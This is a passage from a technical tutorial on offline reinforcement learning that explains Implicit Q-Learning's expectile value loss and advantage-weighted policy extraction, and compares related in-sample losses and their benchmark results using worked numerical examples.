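A SARSA critic averages over the logged behaviour, so a good action that is rare in the log hardly raises the value of the states before it. Taking the maximum over logged actions would fix this in a small tabular problem, but not with continuous states, where the log usually holds one action per state. In IQL, Kostrikov and colleagues keep SARSA's approach but replace the ordinary squared error, which is minimised at the mean of its targets. Their asymmetric squared error has its minimum nearer the highest targets and still requires only logged actions.

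### The expectile

For a level $\tau$ between 0 and 1, the $\tau$-expectile of a random quantity $x$ is the number $m$ that minimises the expected value of $L_2^\tau(x-m)$, where

$$L_2^\tau(u) = |\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)|\,u^2.$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}(u<0)$ is 1 when $x$ lies below $m$ and 0 otherwise. Values above $m$ therefore get weight $\tau$, and values below it get weight $1-\tau$. At $\tau=0.5$ the weights are equal and the expectile is the mean. At $\tau=0.9$, a value above $m$ counts nine times as much as a value equally far below.

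Suppose that 90% of the logged actions in some state are worth 0 and 10% are worth 10. The minimum is where the upward and downward pulls balance:

$$\tau \times 0.1 \times (10-m) = (1-\tau) \times 0.9 \times m, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = \frac{\tau}{0.1\,\tau + 0.9\,(1-\tau)}.$$

| $\tau$ | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectile | 1.0 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 9.2 |

The good actions are one-ninth as common as the bad ones, but $\tau=0.9$ gives each of them nine times the weight, so the expectile is halfway between the good and bad values. It is a weighted average of the logged values, so it cannot exceed the highest of them, 10.

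An expectile, unlike a maximum, depends on how often the best action occurs. If only 1% of the actions were worth 10, the 0.9-expectile would be 0.8 and the 0.99-expectile would be 5.0. Kostrikov and colleagues compare $\tau$ to the number of candidate actions in BCQ. In the 10% example, the best of seven random draws from the log is worth 5.2 on average, about the same as the 0.9-expectile.

Quantiles could be used instead of expectiles, but in this example a quantile is 0 at every level below 0.9 and 10 at every level above it. Kostrikov and colleagues found that expectiles worked somewhat better, and expectiles need only a small change to the usual squared error.

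In the stop-or-go example from the previous section, $\tau$ changes the agent's decision. The logged action is left (worth 1) nine times out of ten and right (worth 2) once. At $\tau=0.9$ the state is worth 1.5, so "go" is worth $0.9 \times 1.5 = 1.35$, which beats the 1.2 for stopping. At $\tau=0.7$, "go" is worth only 1.09, so the agent stops. The decision switches at about $\tau=0.82$.

### Lucky outcomes

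Kostrikov and colleagues rejected the most direct design, which applies the lopsided loss directly to the SARSA error, $r + \gamma Q_{\hat\theta}(s',a') - Q_\theta(s,a)$. The target varies because the behaviour policy chose different next actions and because the environment produced different next states. An upper expectile favours high values from both sources, but the agent controls only the actions.

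An action that gives a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability has a mean reward of 5, but the 0.9-expectile of its rewards is 9. Another action always gives 7, so its expectile is 7. An agent that compared the expectiles would choose the first action and receive, on average, 2 less each time than from the second.

IQL avoids this with a separate network for the state value. Its loss is lopsided and compares only actions:

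$$L_V(\psi) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\; L_2^\tau\big( Q_{\hat\theta}(s,a) - V_\psi(s) \big).$$

The loss for $Q$ is an ordinary squared error, which averages over what the environment did:

$$L_Q(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim\mathcal{D}} \big( r + \gamma V_\psi(s') - Q_\theta(s,a) \big)^2.$$

With enough data, $Q$ is 5 for the gamble and 7 for the safe action. If the log contains both equally often, the 0.9-expectile over actions is 6.8, close to the value of the better one. (Distributional reinforcement learning also estimates more than a mean, but it describes how the return varies with outcomes. IQL looks at how the *average* return varies with the action.)

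If the gamble appears only once in the log and happened to give a reward of 10, the best fit for $Q$ is 10, and neither loss lowers that estimate. In a continuous state space, nearly every state-action pair appears only once, so $Q$ can average over luck only by generalising across similar pairs. Splitting the networks removes a systematic bias but leaves the sampling error, and the upper expectile then favours actions whose values this error inflates.

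Not every method takes this precaution. In *OGBench*, Park and colleagues note that many goal-reaching methods assume deterministic transitions, which biases them toward optimism when the environment is random. They also list D4RL's AntMaze and kitchen tasks as having no random dynamics, so those tasks don't test this half of IQL's design.

### The algorithm in order

IQL trains a state-value network $V_\psi$, two critics, a slowly changing copy of each critic, and a policy $\pi_\phi$. These are the updates, in order:

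| Update | Reads from the log | Computes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State value $V_\psi$ | $s, a$ | The smaller of the two target critics at $(s,a)$, then $L_V$ |
| 2. Both critics $Q_\theta$ | $s, a, r, s'$ | The target $r + \gamma V_\psi(s')$, then $L_Q$ |
| 3. Target critics $Q_{\hat\theta}$ | nothing | A 0.5% step towards the current critics |
| 4. Policy $\pi_\phi$ | $s, a$ | A weight for the logged action, then weighted imitation |

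The first three updates repeat until the values settle. The fourth can run alongside them or in a separate loop afterwards.

Unlike SARSA updates, these updates don't use the next action $a'$, because $V_\psi(s')$ already summarises the actions at $s'$. Training evaluates the critics only at logged state-action pairs, so an inflated value for the unlogged action "jump" can't enter a target.

At 0.5% per step, a target critic needs about 140 steps to cover half the distance to a fixed critic.

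The two critics learn from the same targets but start from different random weights, so their errors partly differ. Taking the smaller value discards an overestimate unless both critics share it. This precaution comes from TD3. It probably matters more in IQL, because at $\tau=0.9$ the loss for $V$ weights positive errors nine times as heavily as negative ones. Taking the minimum can also make values too low. Park, Li and Levine (2025) found in *Flow Q-Learning* that, in tests of a newer actor-critic method, the mean of two critics often led to better policies than the minimum.

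At $\tau=0.5$, the state value is the average over logged actions, and IQL learns $Q^\beta$, like SARSA. Kostrikov and colleagues proved under idealised conditions that, as $\tau$ approaches 1, the exact solution approaches the best value that in-support actions can achieve. Between these values of $\tau$, the critic carries out several steps of improvement, because each target contains a next-state value weighted towards the better actions, and that value was itself learned from targets weighted the same way at the following state.

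This relies on $V_\psi$ generalising across states. If each logged state had only one action and the network were flexible enough to fit every state separately, it could set $V(s)$ equal to $Q(s,a)$ everywhere, and the loss would be zero at every $\tau$. The target for $Q$ would then use the value of the next logged action, which is the SARSA target again. The expectile has an effect only because the network gives similar states similar values, so one output has to fit the values of several logged actions. How close a given $\tau$ brings $V$ to the value of the best logged action therefore depends on the network and the data as well as on the formula.

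### Turning the values into a policy

None of the value losses contains a policy, so IQL needs a further step to produce one. It uses advantage-weighted regression (AWR), a form of the exponentially weighted imitation from the previous section. AWR maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}} \Big( \exp\big( \eta\,( Q_{\hat\theta}(s,a) - V_\psi(s) ) \big) \log \pi_\phi(a|s) \Big).$$

The inverse temperature $\eta$ sets how strongly the weights favour better actions. (Kostrikov and colleagues write it as $\beta$.) At $\eta=0$ every action has weight 1, so the result is plain imitation.

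In the state with left and right, the value at $\tau=0.9$ is 1.5, so the advantage is −0.5 for left and +0.5 for right. At $\eta=3$ the weights are 0.22 for left and 4.5 for right. Right appears in only a tenth of the data, but the policy that best fits the weighted data picks it 69% of the time. At $\eta=10$ it picks right more than 99.9% of the time. Jump has no logged example, so AWR never evaluates its value.

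Within one state, $V$ scales all the weights equally, so it doesn't change which action the policy makes most likely. Across states, $V$ affects the policy because a network fits some states better than others, and the states whose logged actions have values far above $V$ influence the fit most. Kostrikov and colleagues cap the weights at 100 so that a few transitions don't dominate the fit.

The policy never feeds back into the critic, which avoids the feedback loop that harmed the iterative methods in the previous section. Errors can still spread through $V$, because it gives more weight to logged actions with high estimated values, even when those estimates are too high. AWR also has weaknesses that affect how IQL compares with newer methods.

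### A maze with one good run

Kostrikov and colleagues first compared IQL with a one-step method in a small U-shaped maze with one start and one goal. Entering the goal earns a reward of 10 and every other transition earns 0, with $\gamma=0.9$. One time in four, the agent lands in a random state instead of the one it chose. The log contains 1 optimal run and 99 runs of uniformly random actions.

Random behaviour seldom reaches the goal, so $Q^\beta$ falls quickly with distance from the goal. Far away, the differences between actions are small compared with the noise, and the one-step policy was highly suboptimal. With $\tau=0.95$, IQL's values closely matched the true optimal values, and its policy was much better.

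The random transitions make this a more demanding test than a deterministic maze, because an asymmetric loss on the full target would probably have credited actions for lucky jumps towards the goal. Otherwise the maze suits IQL well, since its rewards, unlike those in Brandfonbrener and colleagues' gridworld, have no noise, and repeated improvement therefore has few false rewards to exploit. The evidence is also limited to value maps from one small problem, with no scores over many runs.

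### Locomotion and AntMaze in 2021

On D4RL, Kostrikov and colleagues used $\tau=0.7$ and $\eta=3$ for locomotion, and $\tau=0.9$ and $\eta=10$ for AntMaze. These are the total scores over nine locomotion datasets and six AntMaze datasets:

| Method | Locomotion | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 466.7 | 100.2 |
| Cloning the best 10% of runs | 666.2 | 134.2 |
| AWAC | 450.7 | 107.7 |
| One-step | 684.6 | 125.3 |
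| TD3+BC | 677.4 | 163.8 |
| CQL | 698.5 | 303.6 |
| IQL | 692.4 | 378.0 |

The locomotion results provide little evidence about critics. IQL, CQL and the one-step method score within 14 points of each other over nine datasets, and imitating the best tenth of the runs, which requires no value function, comes within 5% of the top score.

IQL clearly outperformed the one-step method on AntMaze's medium and large mazes. It scored 71.2 and 70.0 on the two medium datasets and 39.6 and 47.5 on the two large ones, while the one-step method scored 0.3 on one medium dataset and 0 on the other three. These four datasets account for about 90% of the 253-point gap between the two methods' total AntMaze scores. On the varied dataset for the smallest maze, IQL scored 62.2 and the one-step method 60.7, and CQL beat both with 84.0.

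The one-step baseline also extracted its policy by exponentially weighted imitation, much as AWR does. Because the actors are so similar, the AntMaze gap is good evidence that the critic made the difference. But the comparison isn't controlled, because the one-step results came from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, who used considerably different batch and network sizes from the other methods. Kostrikov and colleagues warn that this makes direct comparison difficult. It would be surprising if network size alone reduced a score of 70 to 0, but we can't rule that out from this table.

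AWAC seems to offer a similar comparison, since its actor also imitates by advantage but its critic bootstraps from the actor's own actions. However, its score of 107.7 in the 2021 ranking may reflect the implementation or the data version rather than the lack of an in-sample critic. On the regenerated D4RL data that Younis and colleagues published in 2026, AWAC had the best AntMaze average and IQL was well behind.

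IQL also trained faster than CQL, taking 20 minutes for a million updates compared with 80 in the same software framework. On the kitchen and dexterous-hand tasks, IQL's total scores were only slightly higher than those of imitation learning.

### The effect of τ

Changing $\tau$ while keeping the code, data and actor objective fixed is a cleaner test of the critic. When Kostrikov and colleagues did this on AntMaze, larger values of $\tau$ led to better scores, and they call a large expectile crucial on these tasks. This fits the one-step comparison, since IQL's critic becomes a SARSA critic at $\tau = 0.5$. The test doesn't isolate the critic perfectly, because a higher $\tau$ also raises $V$, which changes the weights AWR gives to different states.

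The choice of $\tau$ matters so much in a maze because its effect compounds over many decisions. Suppose that reaching a reward of 10 takes ten correct choices in a row, that 10% of the logged actions are correct at each choice, and that any mistake ends the run with no reward. Ignoring discounting, a critic that averages over logged actions values the start at about a billionth. At $\tau=0.9$, each step halves the value, so the start is worth about 0.01. At $\tau=0.99$ it is worth 4.2, and a true maximum would give 10. The effect is milder in AntMaze, where a wrong step usually only delays the agent, but worse logged actions still lower the estimate at every state.

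Kostrikov and colleagues note that a very high $\tau$ makes the optimisation harder, and they tune $\tau$. At $\tau=0.99$ a positive error counts 99 times as much as a negative one, so the value of a state can depend on a few overrated or lucky transitions. A learner with no access to the environment has no direct way to find out which $\tau$ works best. It helps that Kostrikov and colleagues used one setting for all six AntMaze datasets.

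Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this dilution hurts IQL on long tasks with sparse rewards. The argument about rare actions is sound, as the chain shows, but the puzzle they cite is weak evidence for it. In that puzzle, a robot arm presses buttons on a 4×4 grid, and a plain Q-learning critic did far better than standard IQL. However, the Q-learning critic chose among actions proposed by an imitation policy, while standard IQL used a different actor. When the IQL critic also chose among proposals, it reached 84% and the Q-learning critic 87%, a difference well within the variation between seeds.

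### Fine-tuning online

A policy learned offline is often trained further in the real environment. With IQL, the agent acts, adds its transitions to the log, and continues with the same updates.

In the 2021 experiments, IQL's AntMaze total rose from 370.1 to 473.7 after a million steps of interaction. CQL's rose from 151.5 to 231.1, and AWAC's barely changed. The comparison with CQL overstates IQL's advantage, because Kostrikov and colleagues could not reproduce CQL's published offline scores in this experiment, and CQL started from about half of its earlier total of 303.6. This does not affect IQL's own gain of about 100 points.

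The gain does not carry over to newer tasks. Park, Li and Levine fine-tuned IQL for a million steps on five OGBench tasks, and it improved on none. It fell from 14% to 10% in a scene with a drawer and a window, and from 21% to 16% when steering a humanoid through a maze. The scene task is learnable with this much interaction, since RLPD, a method designed for online learning with prior data, reached 100% on it. In the same comparison, IQL improved on all six AntMaze datasets, rising from 27 to 64 on one of the large mazes.

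One likely reason is that AWR learns only by imitating actions in the log. An agent that almost never succeeds adds few successes to the log for AWR to imitate, and IQL's offline success rate was much lower on most of these OGBench tasks than on AntMaze.

### IQL in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, Park, Li and Levine regarded D4RL as saturated and used OGBench as their main test. Their method, flow Q-learning (FQL), trains two policy networks together. One is a flow policy, a generative model that imitates the logged actions by turning random noise into an action through a series of small steps. It can represent several distinct ways of acting in one state, whereas a Gaussian policy has to merge them into one. The other network produces an action in a single step and learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly while staying close to the flow policy's actions. FQL's critic bootstraps from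 this one-step network, so its targets are not in-sample.

Across ten OGBench environments with five tasks each, IQL averaged 23%, FQL 44% and imitation 3%. ReBRAC, a refinement of TD3+BC, averaged 31% with a Gaussian policy like IQL's, so flow policies can't explain all of IQL's deficit. IQL beat ReBRAC on the medium humanoid maze (33% against 22%) but lost on the large ant maze (53% against 81%). On D4RL's AntMaze, IQL averaged 57 and FQL 84. *DeFlow* (Mu and Zhang, 2026) lists the same scores for IQL, so its tables are not independent evidence about IQL, but they show newer methods with a larger lead over IQL on some manipulation tasks. The paper's own method, which adds a small correction to a flow policy's actions, reached 40% on moving two cubes, where IQL reached 7%.

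IQL does even worse on the harder manipulation tasks in *Generative Value Classifier* (Swerdlow, Dong and Finn, 2026). Across 35 tasks with cubes, puzzles and sparse-reward scenes, IQL averaged under 3%, barely better than imitation. The paper's method, whose critic estimates how likely an action is under each possible return, averaged 49%.

These numbers measure IQL's critic in combination with AWR and a Gaussian policy, so they can understate how good the critic is. In the same table, a variant that also learns by expectile regression, but picks the best of several actions from a flow policy, averaged 32%. Lin and colleagues found a similar effect on 30 goal-reaching tasks. Average success with the IQL critic rose from 47.9% to 68.5% when it was used to rank actions proposed by an imitation policy instead of to train an actor. IQL's low scores therefore come largely from how it turns values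 into actions.

Researchers still use IQL. *RM-VLM* (2026), a system that uses a vision-language model to derive rewards from a written task description, trains its robot policies with IQL by default. When tested in place of IQL, FQL scored 0.92 instead of 0.53 on a task of closing and locking, apparently because it was less affected by wrongly labelled rewards, but it did worse than IQL on both cube tasks.

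## Which policy do the learned values describe, and what do other losses change?

IQL learns its values without a policy, and AWR fits one afterwards. In the state where the data has left (worth 1) nine times in ten and right (worth 2) once in ten, IQL at $\tau=0.9$ learns a value of 1.5. Always going left earns 1 and always going right earns 2, so 1.5 is the return of a policy that mixes the two. Kostrikov and colleagues worked out what the values approach as $\tau$ goes to 1, but not which policy they describe at the settings of $\tau$ people use. This matters because the critic's values for earlier actions depend on which actions are taken later. If the trained actor follows a different policy from the one the values describe, they are not the values of its own actions.

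### The policy behind the values

Hansen-Estruch, Kostrikov and colleagues (2023), in *IDQL*, found an answer that covers expectiles and many other losses. Suppose $V(s)$ minimises $\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\beta} f(Q(s,a)-V(s))$, where $\beta$ is the behaviour policy and $f$ is a convex function with zero slope at zero. At the minimum, the derivative vanishes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\beta}\, f'\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big) = 0.$$

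Write $u$ for the difference $Q(s,a)-V(s)$. Since $f$ is convex and flat at zero, $f'(u)$ has the same sign as $u$, so the ratio $f'(u)/u$ is never negative. Using this ratio as a weight $w$ turns the condition into

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\beta}\big(w(s,a)\,u\big) = 0, \qquad w(s,a) = \frac{f'(u)}{u}.$$

Solving for $V$ gives a weighted average of the action values:

$$V(s) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\,(w\,Q)}{\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\, w} = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{imp}}}\, Q(s,a), \qquad \pi_{\text{imp}}(a|s) \propto \beta(a|s)\,w(s,a).$$

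Hansen-Estruch and colleagues call $\pi_{\text{imp}}$ the implicit actor. IQL's target for $Q$, $r+\gamma V(s')$, matches the Bellman equation for $\pi_{\text{imp}}$ because $V(s')$ is the average of $Q$ under that policy at the next state. If the values are exact, IQL's critic is therefore the value function of $\pi_{\text{imp}}$, just as a SARSA critic is the value function of $\beta$.

For the expectile loss, $w$ is proportional to $\tau$ for actions better than $V$ and to $1-\tau$ for worse ones. At $\tau=0.9$, right gets $0.1\times0.9$ and left gets the same, $0.9\times0.1$, so the implicit actor picks each action half the time and its average return is 1.5.

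AWR uses different weights. An expectile weight takes only two values, while AWR's weight grows exponentially with the advantage. Take another state, where the log contains three actions equally often, worth 0, 5 and 10. These are the chances that each policy picks each action:

| Policy | Worth 0 | Worth 5 | Worth 10 | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged behaviour | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 5.00 |
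| Implicit actor, $\tau=0.9$ | 9.1% | 9.1% | 81.8% | 8.64 |
| AWR, $\eta=0.1$ | 18.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% | 6.60 |
| AWR, $\eta=0.3$ | 3.9% | 17.5% | 78.6% | 8.73 |
| AWR, $\eta=1$ | 0.0% | 0.7% | 99.3% | 9.97 |

No $\eta$ makes exponential weights reproduce the implicit actor, which picks the actions worth 0 and 5 equally often. Exponential weights do that only at $\eta=0$, where the action worth 10 is no more likely than the others.

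The mismatch isn't necessarily harmful. The performance difference lemma holds for any starting policy, so with exact values, an actor that shifts probability towards higher $Q$ in every state does at least as well as the implicit actor. AWR with a high $\eta$ is then one more improvement step. But the mismatch can cause mistakes in earlier decisions. Suppose that stopping gives a return of 1.5 in the stop-or-go example. At $\tau=0.9$, "go" has a value of only 1.35, because the implicit actor turns left half the time, so the agent stops. An actor that always turns right would get 1.8 by going.

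The implicit actor is also not the only policy with the right average. In the three-action state, AWR at $\eta\approx0.29$ picks the actions about 4%, 18% and 77% of the time, which also averages 8.64. He, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *AlignIQL*, choose among the matching policies by taking the one closest to the behaviour policy. With KL divergence as the measure of closeness, the solution is

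$$\pi(a|s) \propto \beta(a|s)\,\exp\big(\nu(s)\,Q(s,a)\big).$$

This is AWR with an inverse temperature $\nu(s)$ that varies by state. It is 0.29 in the three-action state and 2.2 in the state with left and right. AWR is therefore a reasonable way to extract a policy from IQL, but a single $\eta$ can't match the critic in every state.

He and colleagues also point out that Hansen-Estruch and colleagues' weights are correct only when $V$ exactly minimises its loss. If a network underestimates $V$ so much that it falls below the average value of the logged actions, $\nu(s)$ turns negative and the matching policy favours *worse* actions. He and colleagues recommend being conservative and following this policy even then. That seems doubtful, since an error in $V$ is not a reason to choose worse actions. Their exact method also needs two extra networks and an exponential loss that makes training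 unstable, so they prefer a simpler approximation, which uses the same weights as AWR in one of its two modes.

### IDQL: imitate first, then choose

The implicit actor can have several separate peaks, for example when a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, but IQL's Gaussian actor can't represent them separately. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues illustrated this with a one-step problem whose two-dimensional actions form three clusters. The Gaussian AWR policy misrepresented the implicit actor at every inverse temperature they showed.

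Their method, IDQL, keeps IQL's critic and trains a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an action by repeatedly denoising it, to imitate the logged actions. To act, IDQL draws $N$ candidate actions from the model, weights each by $w(s,a)$, and samples one. In practice, they got better results by ignoring the weights and taking the candidate with the highest $Q$. They think this is because the implicit actor always has some chance of taking a poor action, which fits the view of extraction as a further improvement step.

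IDQL evaluates the critic at generated actions, so the extrapolation problem returns when the agent acts. A plain network generated many outlying actions, and on AntMaze the score fell as the number of candidate actions, $N$, increased. A better-regularised network generated fewer outliers, and the score then depended much less on $N$.

IDQL totalled 739.2 on the nine locomotion datasets, compared with 692.4 for IQL, and 474.6 on AntMaze, compared with 378.0. When Hansen-Estruch and colleagues reran IQL and allowed both methods only one tuned setting per domain, IDQL totalled 439.3 on AntMaze and IQL totalled 368.4. Both methods learn the critic with the same loss and the same $\tau$, so most of the gain probably comes from the actor. But the gain is not evidence that matching the implicit actor helps, because IDQL takes the best candidate action, which does not match the implicit actor.

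### Other losses on the action values

The theorem makes it possible to compare losses by the policies they imply. In this table, $u$ is again $Q(s,a)-V(s)$:

| Loss | Value it learns | Policy it describes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectile, $\lvert\tau-\mathbb{1}(u<0)\rvert\,u^2$ | A mean weighted towards good actions | Two weights, $\tau$ and $1-\tau$ | Good actions count for little when they are rare |
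| Quantile, $\lvert\tau-\mathbb{1}(u<0)\rvert\,\lvert u\rvert$ | The level that a share $\tau$ of actions fall below | Mostly actions close to that level | Ignores how much better the top actions are |
| Exponential, $e^{\eta u}-\eta u$ | $\frac{1}{\eta}\log\mathbb{E}_\beta\, e^{\eta Q}$ | AWR, minus a charge for leaving the data | Large positive errors dominate |
| Sparse | A mean minus a charge for leaving the data | Weights that rise linearly from a cut-off | Discards every action below the cut-off |

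The quantile loss implies a strange policy. Its weights are proportional to $1/|Q-V|$, so actions near the quantile get more weight than better ones. The weight is undefined at the quantile itself, because the loss has a corner there. In the state with left and right, every $\tau$ below 0.9 gives a value of 1 and a policy that always goes left. Even so, Hansen-Estruch and colleagues found that quantiles worked well on D4RL when the agent took the best of several candidate actions. Choosing the best candidate doesn't use the implied policy, so that policy affects only the targets.

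#### The exponential loss

Setting the derivative of the exponential loss to zero gives $\mathbb{E}_\beta\, e^{\eta(Q-V)}=1$, and solving for $V$ gives the value in the table, a log-sum-exp. This value is close to the mean of $Q$ for small $\eta$ and to the maximum for large $\eta$.

This loss fits AWR exactly, in one sense. The condition $\mathbb{E}_\beta\, e^{\eta(Q-V)}=1$ makes AWR's weights average to 1, so $\beta(a|s)\,e^{\eta(Q-V)}$ is already a proper policy. Its average value is higher than $V$, though, because

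$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\beta(\cdot|s)\big).$$

At $\eta=3$, AWR turns right 69% of the time and earns an average return of 1.69, but $V$ is 1.36. The difference of 0.33 is a penalty for departing from the logged behaviour. The critic and the actor now solve the same problem, which is to earn a high return while staying near the data. However, every target now includes the penalty.

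The log-sum-exp value depends less than the expectile on how often the good action occurs. At $\eta=10$, the state's log-sum-exp value is 1.77. If right made up only 1% of the data, that value would still be 1.54, while the 0.9-expectile would fall to 1.08.

*Extreme Q-Learning* (Garg, Hejna and colleagues, 2023) bases this loss on the statistics of extremes. The maximum of many noisy numbers tends towards a skewed distribution called the Gumbel distribution, and Q-learning repeatedly takes maxima over noisy estimates. Squared error corresponds to assuming Gaussian errors, so the paper assumes Gumbel errors instead and derives the exponential loss by maximum likelihood. In a simulated running task, SAC's Bellman errors were skewed and fitted a Gumbel distribution better than a Gaussian. The paper notes that errors in a real network are correlated, which may weaken the effect. Its offline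 algorithm doesn't depend on this explanation, since the log-sum-exp is also the optimal value when the objective penalises a policy's KL divergence from the policy that collected the data.

With one setting per domain, Extreme Q-learning totalled 725 on locomotion and 386 on AntMaze, compared with 692 and 378 for IQL. The gap was wider on three datasets from a simulated kitchen, at 201 against 160. Tuning for each dataset raised Extreme Q-learning's totals to 753, 421 and 219. According to Hansen-Estruch and colleagues, these results use the best evaluation during training, which a strictly offline learner could not identify. The 8-point difference on AntMaze is therefore weak evidence of which loss is better.

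The exponential loss makes training difficult. At $\eta=3$, an action valued 2 above $V$ pulls it up about 400 times as hard as an action valued 2 below pulls it down. For the 0.9-expectile, the ratio is 9. One overestimated action can therefore dominate a batch. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the loss is difficult to optimise and list stability as future work. In Hansen-Estruch and colleagues' comparison on D4RL, the exponential loss was unstable and scored worse than expectiles and quantiles, and expectiles did best with greedy extraction. This comparison is the most direct test of the losses because it keeps the rest of the method the same, though the exponential loss might have done better with more tuning.

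*Stabilizing Extreme Q-learning by Maclaurin Expansion* (2024) addresses this instability by replacing the exponential with the first terms of its power series. Stopping after the quadratic term gives the ordinary squared error, which learns the mean. Adding further terms moves the learned value back toward the high values, but also makes the loss more sensitive to large errors.

#### The sparse loss

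Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Offline RL with No OOD Actions*, derive a family of in-sample losses from one objective: maximise the return minus a charge that depends on the ratio $\pi(a|s)/\beta(a|s)$. They call this implicit value regularisation. If the charge is the logarithm of the ratio, the result is the exponential loss again, in a method they call EQL. (Hansen-Estruch and colleagues use the same abbreviation for Extreme Q-learning.)

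Their other method, sparse Q-learning or SQL, charges for the ratio itself. The best policy then has the form

$$\pi(a|s) = \beta(a|s)\,\max\Big(0,\ \frac{Q(s,a)-c(s)}{2\alpha}\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the charge and $c(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the three-action state with $\alpha=1$, the cut-off $c$ is 4.5. The policy picks the action worth 10 about 92% of the time, the action worth 5 about 8% of the time, and the action worth 0 never.

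SQL gives bad actions zero weight, while an expectile always gives them some. Xu and colleagues report that this sparsity makes their algorithms more robust than IQL when the data are noisy. SQL's weights also grow linearly, while EQL's grow exponentially, which should make SQL less sensitive to a single action whose value is overestimated.

#### What these losses do about luck

All four losses can handle lucky transitions by using separate networks for $Q$ and $V$, as IQL does. Garg and colleagues use this design, but they also describe a simpler version for deterministic environments that applies the exponential loss directly to the $Q$ targets. In a random environment, that version would badly overestimate values. At $\eta=1$, for example, it would value an equal chance of 0 or 10 at 9.3 instead of 5.

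As with IQL, separate networks don't remove the error from actions that appear only once in the log, and the exponential loss gives the most weight to those whose outcomes were good by chance.

### A softmax that ignores how often actions occur

All of the losses above weight an action by how often the log contains it. The in-sample softmax of Xiao and colleagues removes this dependence. Its state value at temperature $T$ is

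$$V(s) = T \log \sum_{a:\,\beta(a|s)>0} e^{Q(s,a)/T},$$

and its policy is proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/T}$ over the supported actions. Compared with the exponential loss at $\eta=1/T$, only the factor $\beta(a|s)$ has gone. At $T=1/3$ the softmax policy goes right 95% of the time, compared with 69% for AWR. The state value is 2.02, slightly above the value of the best action, because the underlying objective adds a bonus for keeping the policy random.

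Logged actions are enough to estimate the sum, since

$$\sum_{a:\,\beta(a|s)>0} e^{Q(s,a)/T} = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\beta}\left(\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/T}}{\beta(a|s)}\right).$$

Dividing by the action's probability cancels the effect of its frequency. This requires estimating $\beta(a|s)$, but only at logged actions, so no model has to generate new actions.

Xiao and colleagues proved that, in a finite table, the method's values converge to a unique solution from any starting point, because each exact update multiplies their distance from that solution by at most $\gamma$. A version that alternates between evaluating and improving a policy converges to the same solution. As $T$ approaches 0, the values approach those of the best policy that uses only in-support actions.

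Their practical algorithm, InAC, departs from the theory by training $V$ on actions sampled from the current actor instead of logged actions. If an untrained actor outputs jump, the critic's false value of 5 enters $V$ and then the next target. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that the error fades because the actor's loss pulls the actor back towards logged actions. That is plausible, but it means InAC only tends towards in-sample values and lacks IQL's strict exclusion of unseen actions.

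The first test of InAC was in a gridworld of four connected rooms, with all values set too high at the start so that unlogged actions would look attractive. InAC reached the same policy as an oracle that used exact counts to exclude unlogged actions. Ordinary Q-learning sometimes failed completely. IQL did poorly when most of the logged actions were bad, as expected, because its values depend on how often each action was logged.

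On locomotion data from four simulated robots, InAC scored significantly better than IQL on all four types of dataset in a sign test over 40 runs. IQL came close on many tasks, but not on the medium-replay data for Hopper and the two-legged walker, which include behaviour from early in training. This supports the explanation about skewed data. But InAC changes the actor as well as the critic, so these results don't isolate the effect of the softmax.

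Like IQL, the softmax averages over lucky transitions through its squared-error loss for $Q$. But it is more sensitive to small samples, because an action that appears in the log once, with a lucky outcome, counts as much as one that appears a hundred times. In methods that weight actions by frequency, a rare action has less influence, whether it is good or only lucky.

### Resampling logged actions to evaluate a chosen policy

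Another way to settle whose values the critic learns is to choose the policy first. Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *In-Sample Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep an explicit actor and evaluate it using only logged actions. (Despite the name, this is not Xiao and colleagues' InAC.)

Suppose the current actor picks left and right equally often, but the log has nine lefts for every right. The ratio $\pi(a|s)/\beta(a|s)$ is 0.56 for left and 5 for right. Importance sampling, the standard correction, multiplies each update by this ratio. Resampling instead draws transitions from the log with probabilities proportional to the ratio, then applies ordinary updates. The drawn actions are half left and half right, so their average is 1.5, the correct value for this actor.

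Reweighting and resampling both estimate the same average, but a few very large ratios can make reweighted updates erratic. In *Importance Resampling for Off-policy Prediction*, Schlegel, Chung and colleagues (2019) found that resampling gave lower-variance updates and learned from fewer samples in several small environments. Zhang and colleagues report that their policy evaluation is unbiased and in many cases has lower variance than importance sampling. Their method scored competitively on locomotion and AntMaze.

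The evaluation averages over both actions and outcomes, so it isn't inherently biased toward lucky outcomes. But the actor keeps improving against values from the same log, so it repeatedly exploits their errors, a problem one-step methods avoid. If the actor shifts toward an action that occurs only once in the data, resampling draws that one transition repeatedly and can't supply the other outcomes the action might have had.

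### Expectiles on outcomes instead of actions

Some methods from 2026 keep the expectile but apply it differently. *Mitigating OOD overoptimism via in-sample value function in offline reinforcement learning* (2026) uses in-sample expectile values as a regulariser against inflated values for unseen actions. Two other methods apply the expectile to whole sequences of logged experience, which changes how they handle luck.

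#### Multi-step targets

*Upper-Expectile Multi-Step Q-Learning for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Ghanem and Ghogho, 2026) introduces ENQ, which, like SHARSA, starts from $n$-step targets. These targets add up $n$ logged rewards before bootstrapping, so an action's target depends on the logged actions that followed it, even if a better policy would have acted differently. ENQ fits $Q(s,a)$ to an upper expectile of these targets, which gives good continuations more weight.

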